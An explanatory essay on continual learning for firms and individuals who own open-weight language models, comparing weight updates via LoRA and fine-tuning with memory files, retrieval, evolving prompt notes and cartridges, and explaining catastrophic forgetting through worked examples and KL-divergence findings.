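# Continual learning in open-weight models that firms and individuals own

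## What does continual learning mean for a model its user owns?

Continual learning is a machine-learning model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after its first training has ended. People do this without trying. A new employee who hears on Monday that the firm has renamed a product will use the new name on Tuesday. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly do not work this way. Once a developer releases a model, it stays the same however many people use it. Products that seem to remember their users usually save notes and show them to the model again.

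Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also keep training it. The developer publishes the model under a licence that lets others run it and train it further. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. A firm or individual that has one can update it as new information comes in, or leave it unchanged and keep good notes.

### Weights, context and the gradient step

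A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The calculation takes billions of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the stored numbers used in it. Training sets their values. The largest current models have upwards of a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning. The models in the experiments are closer in size to what a small firm might run, and several have about 8 billion weights.

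The context window is the text a model can read at once when it answers, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. This text affects the answer but doesn't change the model's weights. If a user pastes in a new product name, the model will use it for the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation will start without it.

Training puts the name somewhere more permanent. Suppose that, at the point in a sentence where the new name belongs, the model gives it a probability of 2%. The usual measure of error, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so here it is 3.9. Training software works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. These slopes together make up the gradient. A gradient step then moves each weight $w$ a little way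 in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step moves the weights. After some number of steps, the probability of the name might be 50% and the loss 0.7, and the model will often produce the name even when the context window contains nothing about it. The same steps also change weights that other abilities depend on, which is how catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills through new training, begins.

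A model's weights don't change when it answers a question. The model runs forward from text to probabilities, and no gradient step happens unless somebody arranges one. A full training pass takes three times the arithmetic of a forward run, by Thinking Machines' count, and extra memory. Training also needs a target, and ordinary conversations don't supply the right answer. Users may thank a model for a wrong answer or complain about a right one. A developer who has spent months testing a model also has good reason not to let it drift from the version that passed. So a deployed model stops learning mainly because its developer freezes it, and an owner who is willing to pay for the computing, find the targets and redo the tests can unfreeze it.

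The training target depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model.

### LoRA: training a small correction

Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and every changed version is as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced what is now the standard alternative, which is to leave the original weights fixed and train a small correction to them.

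Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. Take one such matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. (In practice a constant scales the product $BA$.) The number $r$, the rank, is small. Only $A$ and $B$ receive gradient steps. Because $B$ starts out as all zeros, the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins and moves away from it from there.

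A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers coming into the layer to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096. Everything the adapter contributes therefore passes through 16 channels, which restricts the corrections it can make. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs few channels, and this held on their tests. RoBERTa base, a small language model, averaged 87.2 across eight language-understanding tests with 0.3 million trained weights, compared with a published 86.4 for ordinary fine-tuning of all 125 million.

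The method's storage savings matter most to someone who wants many versions. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one adapted version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would then take about 354 gigabytes, including the base, instead of 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. An operator can add the adapter into the base, so that the model runs exactly as fast as before, and can later subtract $BA$ to recover the base and add a different adapter.

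Thinking Machines trained LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and compared each run with full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the two did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA learned more slowly once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. One explanation is that right-or-wrong feedback supplies at most about one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama has some 3 million weights in which to store them. Supervised text supplies much more information, at around one bit per token.

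In their 2021 recipe, Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Thinking Machines later got clearly better results by adapting the other large layers too. The number of trained weights does not explain the difference, because an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion weights did worse than one with 0.24 billion in those other layers.

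These figures allow a rough estimate of how much text an owner's adapter could memorise. A rank-16 adapter across all layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama has about 44 million weights. Earlier research on synthetic data, which Thinking Machines cite, found that networks can store about two bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could memorise roughly 90 million tokens. The estimate is imprecise because the two-bit figure describes the limit of very long training, and useful learning needs far less than memorisation. Still, it suggests that a few thousand company documents would not fill an adapter, though it doesn't show whether the model could use what they contain.

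### What an owner has and lacks

The difference between "open-weight" and "open-source" matters for continual learning, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI in 2024 that requires the weights, the training code and detailed information about the training data. Most open-weight releases don't meet that definition. Their developers publish the weights but usually not the training data. The recipient can run the model, alter it and build on it, but cannot recreate it from scratch or look up what it learned from. The weights are still enough to build a product. Microsoft's Decision-1.1, a model for quick automated choices such as routing and classification, is based on Google's Gemma 4, as Dotson reported in *Microsoft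 rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026).

"Owning" a model here means holding the files and having the right under the licence to run and train them. It does not mean owning the copyright. The practical consequences are large anyway. The owner decides what the model trains on: this year's contracts, say, and not the ones from before the merger. The owner also picks the moment, so nothing changes in the week before an audit, and writes the tests that a new version has to pass. If two departments want opposite habits, each can have its own adapter, and so can a single person who wants a model that writes the way she does. When an update turns out badly, the owner removes the adapter or reloads last month's file. (That restores the model. It does nothing about the emails the bad version sent.)

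When a lab serves one model to millions of people, every update to the shared weights reaches all of them at once. A correction that is right for one hospital may be wrong for another, and something the model learned from one customer might appear in an answer to another. The lab therefore has to find changes that are good for nearly everyone, test them against uses it can only partly foresee, and release them as versions. A firm or person who owns a model avoids most of this difficulty, because updates only have to make the model better for that owner.

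But the lab has the original training data, which it can mix into new training to protect old abilities, while the owner of an open-weight model usually has to find a substitute. The lab also has staff who check whether an update has made the model less safe. And it handles so many conversations that a fault which appears once in 100,000 will show up within hours. In a firm of 40 people the same fault might take years to appear, and the one person who runs into it may not recognise it as a fault.

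There is also a middle position, in which a provider gives each customer a private correction on top of a shared base. This is possible because, as Thinking Machines point out, one server can keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request. Microsoft moved further in this direction in November 2026. Its Foundry platform, where firms build and run AI applications, now lets customers apply reinforcement learning with their own data to supported models while Foundry runs the computing, as Dotson reported. A customer of such a service gets a customised model but may not be able to take it elsewhere. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so $A$ and $B$ are of very little use to a firm that has no right to run $W$ elsewhere.

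### Nadella's case for putting knowledge in weights

The best-known argument for ownership comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who made it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 (transcript in dig.watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Asked whether people misunderstand data sovereignty, he replied that the neglected topic was the sovereignty of a firm. In his account, tacit knowledge sets a firm apart from its competitors. This is the know-how that people build up by working together and mostly never write down, and it gives companies comparative advantages like those of countries in David Ricardo's theory of trade. He argued that a firm that cannot embed this knowledge "in a set of weights in a model that you control" is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere." He added that the location of the data centre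 matters least.

Nadella returned to the subject in June, when he told Stratechery that a firm of the future will have "token capital", meaning AI capability of its own, and that this capital consists of "some set of weights" rather than calls to somebody else's model (*An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, 2026). In September, on the *All-In* podcast, he compared the present arrangement to a database vendor who claims every record the customer stores and can make the records disappear by withdrawing the licence, according to the Chinese-language report by 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*.

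Microsoft stands to gain if firms believe this. In the Stratechery interview, Nadella agreed that the deep customisation he was describing is possible only with Microsoft's own MAI models, and said that licensing them would "grow Foundry revenue", though he also said that customers may tune an open-weight model elsewhere and plug it into Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft will lose its exclusive access to OpenAI's research and models in the early 2030s, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026), so it has reason to want customers who don't depend on any one lab. heise's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026) notes that his position fits awkwardly with Microsoft's existing sovereignty offer to Europeans, which rests heavily on where the data centres are, something Nadella ranked last. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella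 promises a completely new Microsoft* finds it strange that a company that "helped define digital lock-in" is warning about dependence.

None of this makes him wrong. MBI Deep Dives' *Owning the Hill* (2026), an investment newsletter's response, calls his points self-serving but aimed at the right areas, which seems about right. The more serious problem is that his argument combines two separate claims, that a firm should control the system that holds its expertise and that the expertise should be stored in the model's weights. A firm can accept the first without the second by downloading an open-weight model, never training it, and keeping its procedures, past cases and corrections in documents on its own servers for the model to read when needed. This also keeps the firm's expertise from leaking to a model company.

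Much of the support for this reply comes from Nadella himself. In the same Davos conversation, he said that the intelligence layer is "only as good as the context you give it" and that a firm's intellectual property lies in how it combines models with "context engineering or your data." His June 2026 essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, lists a searchable knowledge base alongside private tests and private reinforcement learning. It also proposes judging a company's control by whether it can replace the general-purpose model underneath without losing the "company veteran" expertise built on top. Documents and notes pass that test because any model can read them, but an adapter fails because its weights work only with the base model they were trained on. To carry the expertise over, the firm would have to train again on its saved examples, which makes those examples a more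 durable asset than the adapter.

Nadella's remaining argument is that some of a firm's knowledge is "tacit". An experienced insurance adjuster may settle claims well without being able to explain how, and a document store can't hold an explanation that nobody has written. Training on 20,000 of her past decisions might capture some of that knowledge, though Nadella concedes that early attempts at fine-tuning "kind of didn't work", which he blames on missing tools and poor data collection. But her past decisions are also records, so the firm could instead put the few most similar ones into the context window each time a new claim arrives. How much training on all 20,000 would add to that has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between insurance claims and, say, computer code.

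## How does changing the weights differ from retrieval, memory files and periodic retraining?

Suppose a firm raises its expense limit for meals from 50 to 75 pounds on 1 October, and its assistant, an open-weight model on the firm's own server, has to start giving the new figure. The firm can put the new limit in a memory file, in a searchable document store, in the dataset for the next scheduled retraining, or directly in the weights of the running model. All four methods can work. They differ mostly in what happens when the limit changes again or somebody notices a mistake.

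### One expense limit, stored four ways

To update a memory file, somebody replaces one line of text with a new one, such as "Meals: up to 75 pounds per person from 1 October." A model with memory tools can do this itself. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents under growing contexts, describes such tools, which let a model create, read, update and delete memory files. The software loads the file into the context window at the start of every conversation, so the new limit applies from the next one. If the limit rises to 90 in the spring, the new line replaces the old one and 75 no longer appears in the file. Anyone who suspects an error can open the file to check, and correcting it takes a few seconds. However, the model may still fail to apply the line properly, especially if it is one of 300.

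Retrieval suits a firm whose policies run to thousands of pages. Software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee asks about a dinner, the software embeds the question and puts the few closest passages in the model's context window. A new limit takes effect once the firm has indexed the new policy, usually within minutes. But the old policy stays in the index, as does the 2024 email in which a manager explained the 50-pound rule, and a search can return all three. The firm therefore has to remove outdated passages every time the limit changes. A search can also miss the right passage, because a question about taking a client to the steak place is worded so differently from a paragraph headed "subsistence ceilings". If the software logs the passages it supplied,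 an auditor can trace a wrong answer to its source and delete that passage.

With periodic retraining, the firm edits its training data and leaves the running model unchanged for now. It removes the examples that mention 50 and adds, say, 40 questions about meals with answers that use 75. The next monthly run starts again from the base model and trains a fresh adapter on the whole dataset. The firm waits two weeks on average for that run, and then for the tests. After that, the model can give the right figure without anything in its context window. Another change requires another edit and another wait. Because every version starts from the base model, no trace of the old limit remains, provided the firm found all the examples that contained it. If the new version is worse in some other respect, the firm can return to last month's adapter, but that adapter was trained with the limit at 50.

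Online adaptation cuts the wait to hours. The finance manager corrects the assistant, software turns her correction into several training examples, and after a few gradient steps the model gives the new limit of 75 pounds. These steps start from weights that earlier training had pushed towards the old limit of 50. If the limit later rises to 90, the next steps will start from weights pushed towards 75, and nothing deletes the earlier values. The model might output the correct limit when asked and still reject a dinner costing 70 pounds, because training changes token probabilities rather than editing a record. Someone has to ask many differently worded questions to find such an error. The firm then has to train again or restore a snapshot from before the mistake, and restoring the snapshot also discards everything the model has learned since.

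Training is a strange choice for updating a single number that changes once a year. The reasons to consider it are the compute needed to reread notes repeatedly, the amount a firm knows, and the knowledge that nobody can write down.

### What it costs to read the same notes all day

A 4,000-token memory file, read on 200 requests a day, adds 800,000 input tokens a day. Knowledge stored in the weights adds none, but putting it there requires a training run. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so rereading the file for a day uses as much computation as training on about 267,000 tokens, which is more than a small fine-tuning job needs.

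That comparison makes training look better than it should, because the file holds much more than the expense limit. The limit itself takes up perhaps 20 tokens, which adds up to 4,000 a day. Five training passes over 40 examples of 150 tokens each would take as much computation as rereading that one line for 22 days. Neither amount is large. Writing the examples and testing the new version will probably cost more than the computing, and both have to be repeated with every change.

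Caching makes the notes cheaper still. As a model reads, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The stored lists make up the KV cache. If every request begins with the same unchanged file, the server can keep the file's cache and skip the computation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, measured this with long notes on OpenAI's paid service: 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, and the bill for input fell by 82.6%. At that discount, the firm's 800,000 tokens would cost as much as 139,000 uncached ones. (A firm with its own server has no such bill, but it saves the computing in the same way.)

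The cache still takes up memory, about 130 kilobytes per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama. The memory file therefore occupies half a gigabyte, which is tolerable. A whole policy handbook is harder to accommodate, because long contexts also slow generation. In *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), lengthening the context of such a model from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens reduced the number of tokens per second that one high-end GPU could produce by a factor of 77.

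### How notes lose detail, and how editing them helps

An agent that works for hours will fill its context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary, the software discards the conversation, and work continues from the summary. Suppose the finance manager had explained that the limit is now 75 pounds, except in the Leeds office, where it stays at 50 until January. A summary written in the middle of another job may well keep only the 75-pound limit. The next compaction will work from that summary, so the Leeds exception is lost unless the agent also saved it elsewhere.

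In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a model operated simulated apps such as email in the AppWorld benchmark. It used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its accumulated notes as it goes. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes into 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

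Their alternative, ACE, keeps the notes as a playbook of separate bullet points, so a model never has to rewrite them as a whole. Each bullet has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or done harm. A model call named the Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into new or changed bullets. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook and uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. A bullet about Leeds would survive any number of unrelated edits. Editing was also cheaper than rewriting on one financial test, where maintaining the notes cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

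The same fixed model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the gains can't have come from a stronger teacher. ACE raised its average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector had the right answers during practice, and to 57.2 when it had only the results of its actions, such as whether the code ran. Without such signals, the method can reduce accuracy. On a task of labelling items in financial filings, where the Reflector had no correct labels and updated the playbook as it went, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Bad feedback would harm a training run too, but an accountant can read a playbook and delete the bad lesson.

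*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that improves the instructions a model receives. The optimiser runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks, then gives a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. That model proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the batch, the optimiser adds it to a pool and scores it on a separate set of tasks. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one task, favouring prompts that lead on many. An unusual prompt can therefore still be chosen if it solves a task the others can't.

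One prompt started as a single line asking for a search query and grew into a page of advice. It came to include a rule, which nobody wrote by hand, that if the first search has found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the next query should name the region. The method needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes weights. It would be a poor way to store the 75-pound limit, but it could plausibly develop a good procedure for checking claims.

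### Methods between notes and weights

Cartridges replace the KV cache of a long document with a much smaller one found by training, which changes only the stored keys and values and leaves the model's weights fixed. Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained a cartridge on the raw text. With it, the model could reproduce the document almost perfectly using 1/107 of the memory, but it handled other kinds of questions badly. So they had the model generate and answer questions about pieces of the document, then trained the cartridge on these conversations until the model using it gave nearly the same token probabilities as the model with the relevant text in its context window. This is context distillation, where one model serves as both teacher and student and only the teacher is given the text.

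On average, the cartridges matched ordinary reading while using 38.6 times less memory. Making one for a Llama model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on a server with eight H100 GPUs. That could be worthwhile for a handbook that hundreds of employees consult every day. But when the limit changes, the firm has to train the cartridge again, because nobody can find the 50 among the keys and values and change it.

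Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran their recipe with LoRA adapters in place of the small caches they call cartridges. As the adapters grew, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges over a similar range of sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. Cartridges can also be joined end to end. A model given one cartridge made from AMD's annual report and another made from Pepsi's could answer questions that needed both reports, without further training.

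Test-time training does change weights, though often only for the input at hand. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines it as training that sets up a learning problem, potentially a new one each time, from an individual test case. The version in Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, divides a long document into chunks, typically of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The model processes each chunk with its current weights and then adjusts one matrix $W$ in selected layers before moving on:

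$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, V^{\top} Z$$

$Z$ holds the signals that entered the matrix while the model read the chunk, and $V$ holds targets computed from the tokens that came next. The rule is a gradient step on a loss that falls as the matrix's output agrees more with those targets. The step associates each signal with what followed it. If page 3 gives the meal limit as 75 pounds and the phrase "meal limit" appears again on page 90, the updated matrix makes the model more likely to predict 75.

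The software resets $W$ to its original values at the end of each document, so nothing carries over to the next. The method therefore helps a model read long inputs but not remember them later. The gains are also modest. On RULER, a test of long-context reading, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens with the method and 74.8% without it, after the same extra training in both cases. That training used about 35 billion tokens, which is more than most small owners can manage, so they would need someone else to publish the trained model.

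An owner who wants a lasting change without a training run for every document could use a network that generates adapters. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the base model's internal signals as that model processes a document and produces a LoRA adapter. They trained it on a large collection of texts to produce adapters with which the base model, without the document in its context, gives the same probabilities as it would with the document there. After this one-time training, the hypernetwork can turn a new document into an adapter in less than a second, whereas ordinary context distillation took over 100 seconds per passage. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the base model with these adapters reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context.

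Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks, makes a rank-8 adapter for each and stacks the adapters, so the total rank grows with the document's length. In a test with a four-digit number hidden in filler text, the adapted model found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the base model's context window. More recent designs generate the adapter differently. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), for example, produces the adapter for all layers jointly rather than treating each layer separately, as Doc-to-LoRA does.

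Generated adapters appeal to anyone worried that the 50-pound limit will stay in the weights after it changes. *vSFT* (2026) points out that the owner can store and edit the knowledge as ordinary text and turn it into an adapter only when needed. When the limit changes, the firm corrects the document, discards the old adapter and generates a new one from the base model.

This works well for one document, but a firm has hundreds, and the adapters combine badly. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Gemma model questions about SQuAD passages and scored the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The model scored 66.8 with the adapter for the right passage. With adapters merged by their own improved method, it scored 50.7 for two passages, 29.8 for five and 21.0 for ten. Stacking ten adapters at full strength gave 0.6. They did not test sources that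 contradict each other, such as last year's expenses policy and this year's. A firm could keep the adapters separate and load the right one for each question, but choosing it would require a search, which is a form of retrieval.

### Will better notes and longer contexts be enough?

People who expect notes to suffice can cite the expense limit, which is easier to inspect and correct in text than in weights. Zhang and colleagues add that several models can share one set of notes, and that people can remove specific information from readable notes when the law requires it or an expert spots an error. Note-keeping is also improving quickly. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes beyond ACE by letting an agent revise both the notes and the procedure for building them. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts, and its notes ranged from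 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Developers could go further by training models to write notes and scoring them on how well the next task goes.

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that contexts fill up, that the KV cache soon takes more memory than the model's weights, and that a system which learns continuously must therefore move information out of tokens and into weights. Baseten sells the infrastructure for training and serving specialised models, so it profits if firms agree. The point about memory is sound. For an 8-billion-weight Llama stored at 16 bits per weight, the cache overtakes the weights at around 122,000 tokens. Notes also fill the context. An agent that keeps half of a 128,000-token window free for its work and adds 500 tokens of notes a day will fill the other half in 128 days.

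The knowledge doesn't have to go into the weights. Most notes can stay on disk until a search or a pointer in the memory file brings them into the context, and a cartridge can compress the ones that every request needs. Even Baseten, which accepts that test-time training loses some detail, wants a lossless short-term memory alongside the weights.

Baseten's main example also seems to support the opposite conclusion. Baseten considers fine-tuning for narrow tasks such as summarising documents "essentially solved", because firms have plenty of examples and can retrain when things change. It says the difficult case is a model that works like an employee, which may receive an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. But a memory file handles an instruction given once in words, such as the finance manager's message about the 75-pound limit, well, while gradient training handles it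 badly.

The case for changing the weights is stronger for tacit skill. ACE can record only lessons that a model can extract and put into words, and Zhang and colleagues concede that its notes will lack any lessons that no model can extract. The insurance adjuster's 20,000 past decisions, at 300 tokens each, come to 6 million tokens, far more than the context windows in these experiments can hold, so retrieval would give the model perhaps the ten most similar. If she has learned to distrust claims in which the repair estimate arrives slightly too soon, and this shows up only as a small difference in payouts across thousands of files, ten cases won't reveal it, and she may not know that she does it. Training on all the decisions would at least expose the model to the pattern.

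An owner can also change the weights and put the text in the context window. Charakorn and colleagues found that on two sets of questions about long documents, the model did slightly better with the generated adapter and the text together than with the text alone. They had cut the text to fit the context window, so the adapter may have helped only by supplying what was missing.

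## Why does training on new data damage old abilities?

All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights, so a gradient step that improves one answer also changes others. Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let a model's output be

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and let both weights be 1. The input (1,1) gives 2, and suppose that this is the right answer, learned in earlier training. Now train the model on a single new example, the input (1,0) with a target of 3. The output starts at 1, which is too low. Because $x_2$ is zero, $w_2$ has no influence on this output and doesn't move. Training raises $w_1$ until the weights are (3,1). The new example now comes out right, but the old input (1,1) gives 4.

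The weights (3,−1) fit both examples, giving 3 for the new input and 2 for the old one. Training on the two examples together would find these weights, because the old example lowers $w_2$ whenever the model's output for it is too high. Training on the new example alone never changes $w_2$. So the model loses the old answer because it was trained on the examples one after the other, and a bigger model trained in the same order could lose it too.

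The size of the damage depends on overlap. If the new example's output is too low by $e$, one gradient step on the squared error changes the output for any other input by an amount proportional to

$$\eta \, e \, (x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

where the dot product multiplies the inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. For (1,1) and (1,0) it is 1, so the old output rises exactly as fast as the new one. For (0,1) and (1,0) it is 0, and the output for (0,1) stays where it was. A similar formula holds approximately for language models, with the gradients of two token predictions in place of the inputs, according to Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*. Overlap can also help, since practice on one kind of contract may improve the model's reading of another.

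In a 1989 study, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. By contrast, people who learned a second list of word pairs in a 1959 experiment forgot the first only gradually. French also reports that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, and that interference disappeared in one set of experiments when the network had first trained on a broad sample from a regular domain. Language models have had a great deal of such training, so their losses will probably be milder.

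### Backward and forward transfer

Researchers measure these effects by testing the model on every task after each round of training. Suppose a firm trains its model on insurance claims, then on contracts, then on customer emails, and gets these invented scores:

| After training on | Claims | Contracts | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Claims | 80 | 54 | 58 |
| Contracts | 70 | 85 | 62 |
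| Emails | 62 | 79 | 90 |

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses this average to compare training methods. Write $a_k$ for the score on task $k$ straight after training on it, and $z_k$ for the score on the same task once the model has trained on all $K$ tasks. Then

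$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(z_1 - a_1) + \dots + (z_{K-1} - a_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

The score on claims fell from 80 to 62 and the score on contracts from 85 to 79, so backward transfer is (−18 − 6)/2 = −12, where a negative value means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helped with tasks the model had not yet trained on. With $p_k$ for the score on task $k$ just before training on it, and $b_k$ for the base model's score,

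$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{(p_2 - b_2) + \dots + (p_K - b_K)}{K-1}$$

The model scored 54 on contracts just before training on them, compared with 50 for the base model. It scored 62 on emails just before training on those, compared with 60 for the base model. Forward transfer is the average of these two gains, or +3.

Neither figure covers abilities the model already had when the firm downloaded it, such as arithmetic or following instructions. An owner may not notice their decline for months. The experiments below mostly measure this kind of loss, by testing a model on general benchmarks before and after training it on narrow data.

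### How much do language models forget?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on programming and on mathematics. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, the model scored 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw Python code, it scored 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with a rank-256 adapter.

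Training on mathematics did much less harm. With the raw-text version, full fine-tuning scored 61.3% at the end and the rank-256 adapter scored 61.6%. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages were mostly English sentences, so they were closer to what the model had already learned. Longer training generally made forgetting worse for both subjects.

The adapters forgot less partly because some of them had learned less. On a programming test, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of problems and the rank-64 adapter 41.7%, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning. But the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on that test and still forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning struck a slightly better balance between learning and forgetting.

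Thinking Machines revised the "learns less" half of that title in 2025, finding that LoRA adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size. They stress that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The experiments measured loss and reward on the new material, so they are evidence about learning, not forgetting. An adapter that learns as much might also forget as much.

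LoRA adapters can reduce forgetting but don't prevent it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that the LoRA versions lost less of their original language ability. The exception was RoBERTa base trained at high learning rates, which LoRA needs. There, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that plain LoRA substantially lowered scores outside the new task, and that a penalty on harmful weight changes recovered only about four percentage points.

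### Distance from the base model

Why do two training runs that reach the same score on a new task damage old abilities to different degrees? The best-supported answer uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for the answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the trained model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \ln \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

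It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the trained model rarely gives an answer that the base model often gave.

Take the expense limit again, and suppose the model already gives the right figure half the time:

| Answer | Base model | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on supplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "75 pounds" | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| "seventy-five pounds" | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
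| "50 pounds" | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from the base | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The first model was trained on-policy, meaning on answers the current model had just produced. A checker accepted either wording, and the model trained on the accepted answers in the proportions in which they appeared, so the ratio stayed at four to one. The second model was trained off-policy, meaning on answers from elsewhere, here a person who spells out numbers. It moved twice as far from the base model by this measure, although both trained models are right 99% of the time.

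Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this distance explains forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, with example answers from other AI models for mathematics and chemistry. Others used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the base. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that a badly chosen learning rate couldn't decide the result. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

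To find out what drove the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They measured forgetting by how much the network lost its ability to recognise items of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

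In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the starting network's probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage therefore comes from the answers a model trains on, so supervised fine-tuning can have it too. On the chemistry questions, they had the model generate answers and trained it only on the correct ones, without making the wrong ones less likely. This preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. An off-policy method that did make wrong answers less likely behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

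Owners can make this measurement without any old data by running the base and adapted models on the same new prompts and comparing their probabilities.

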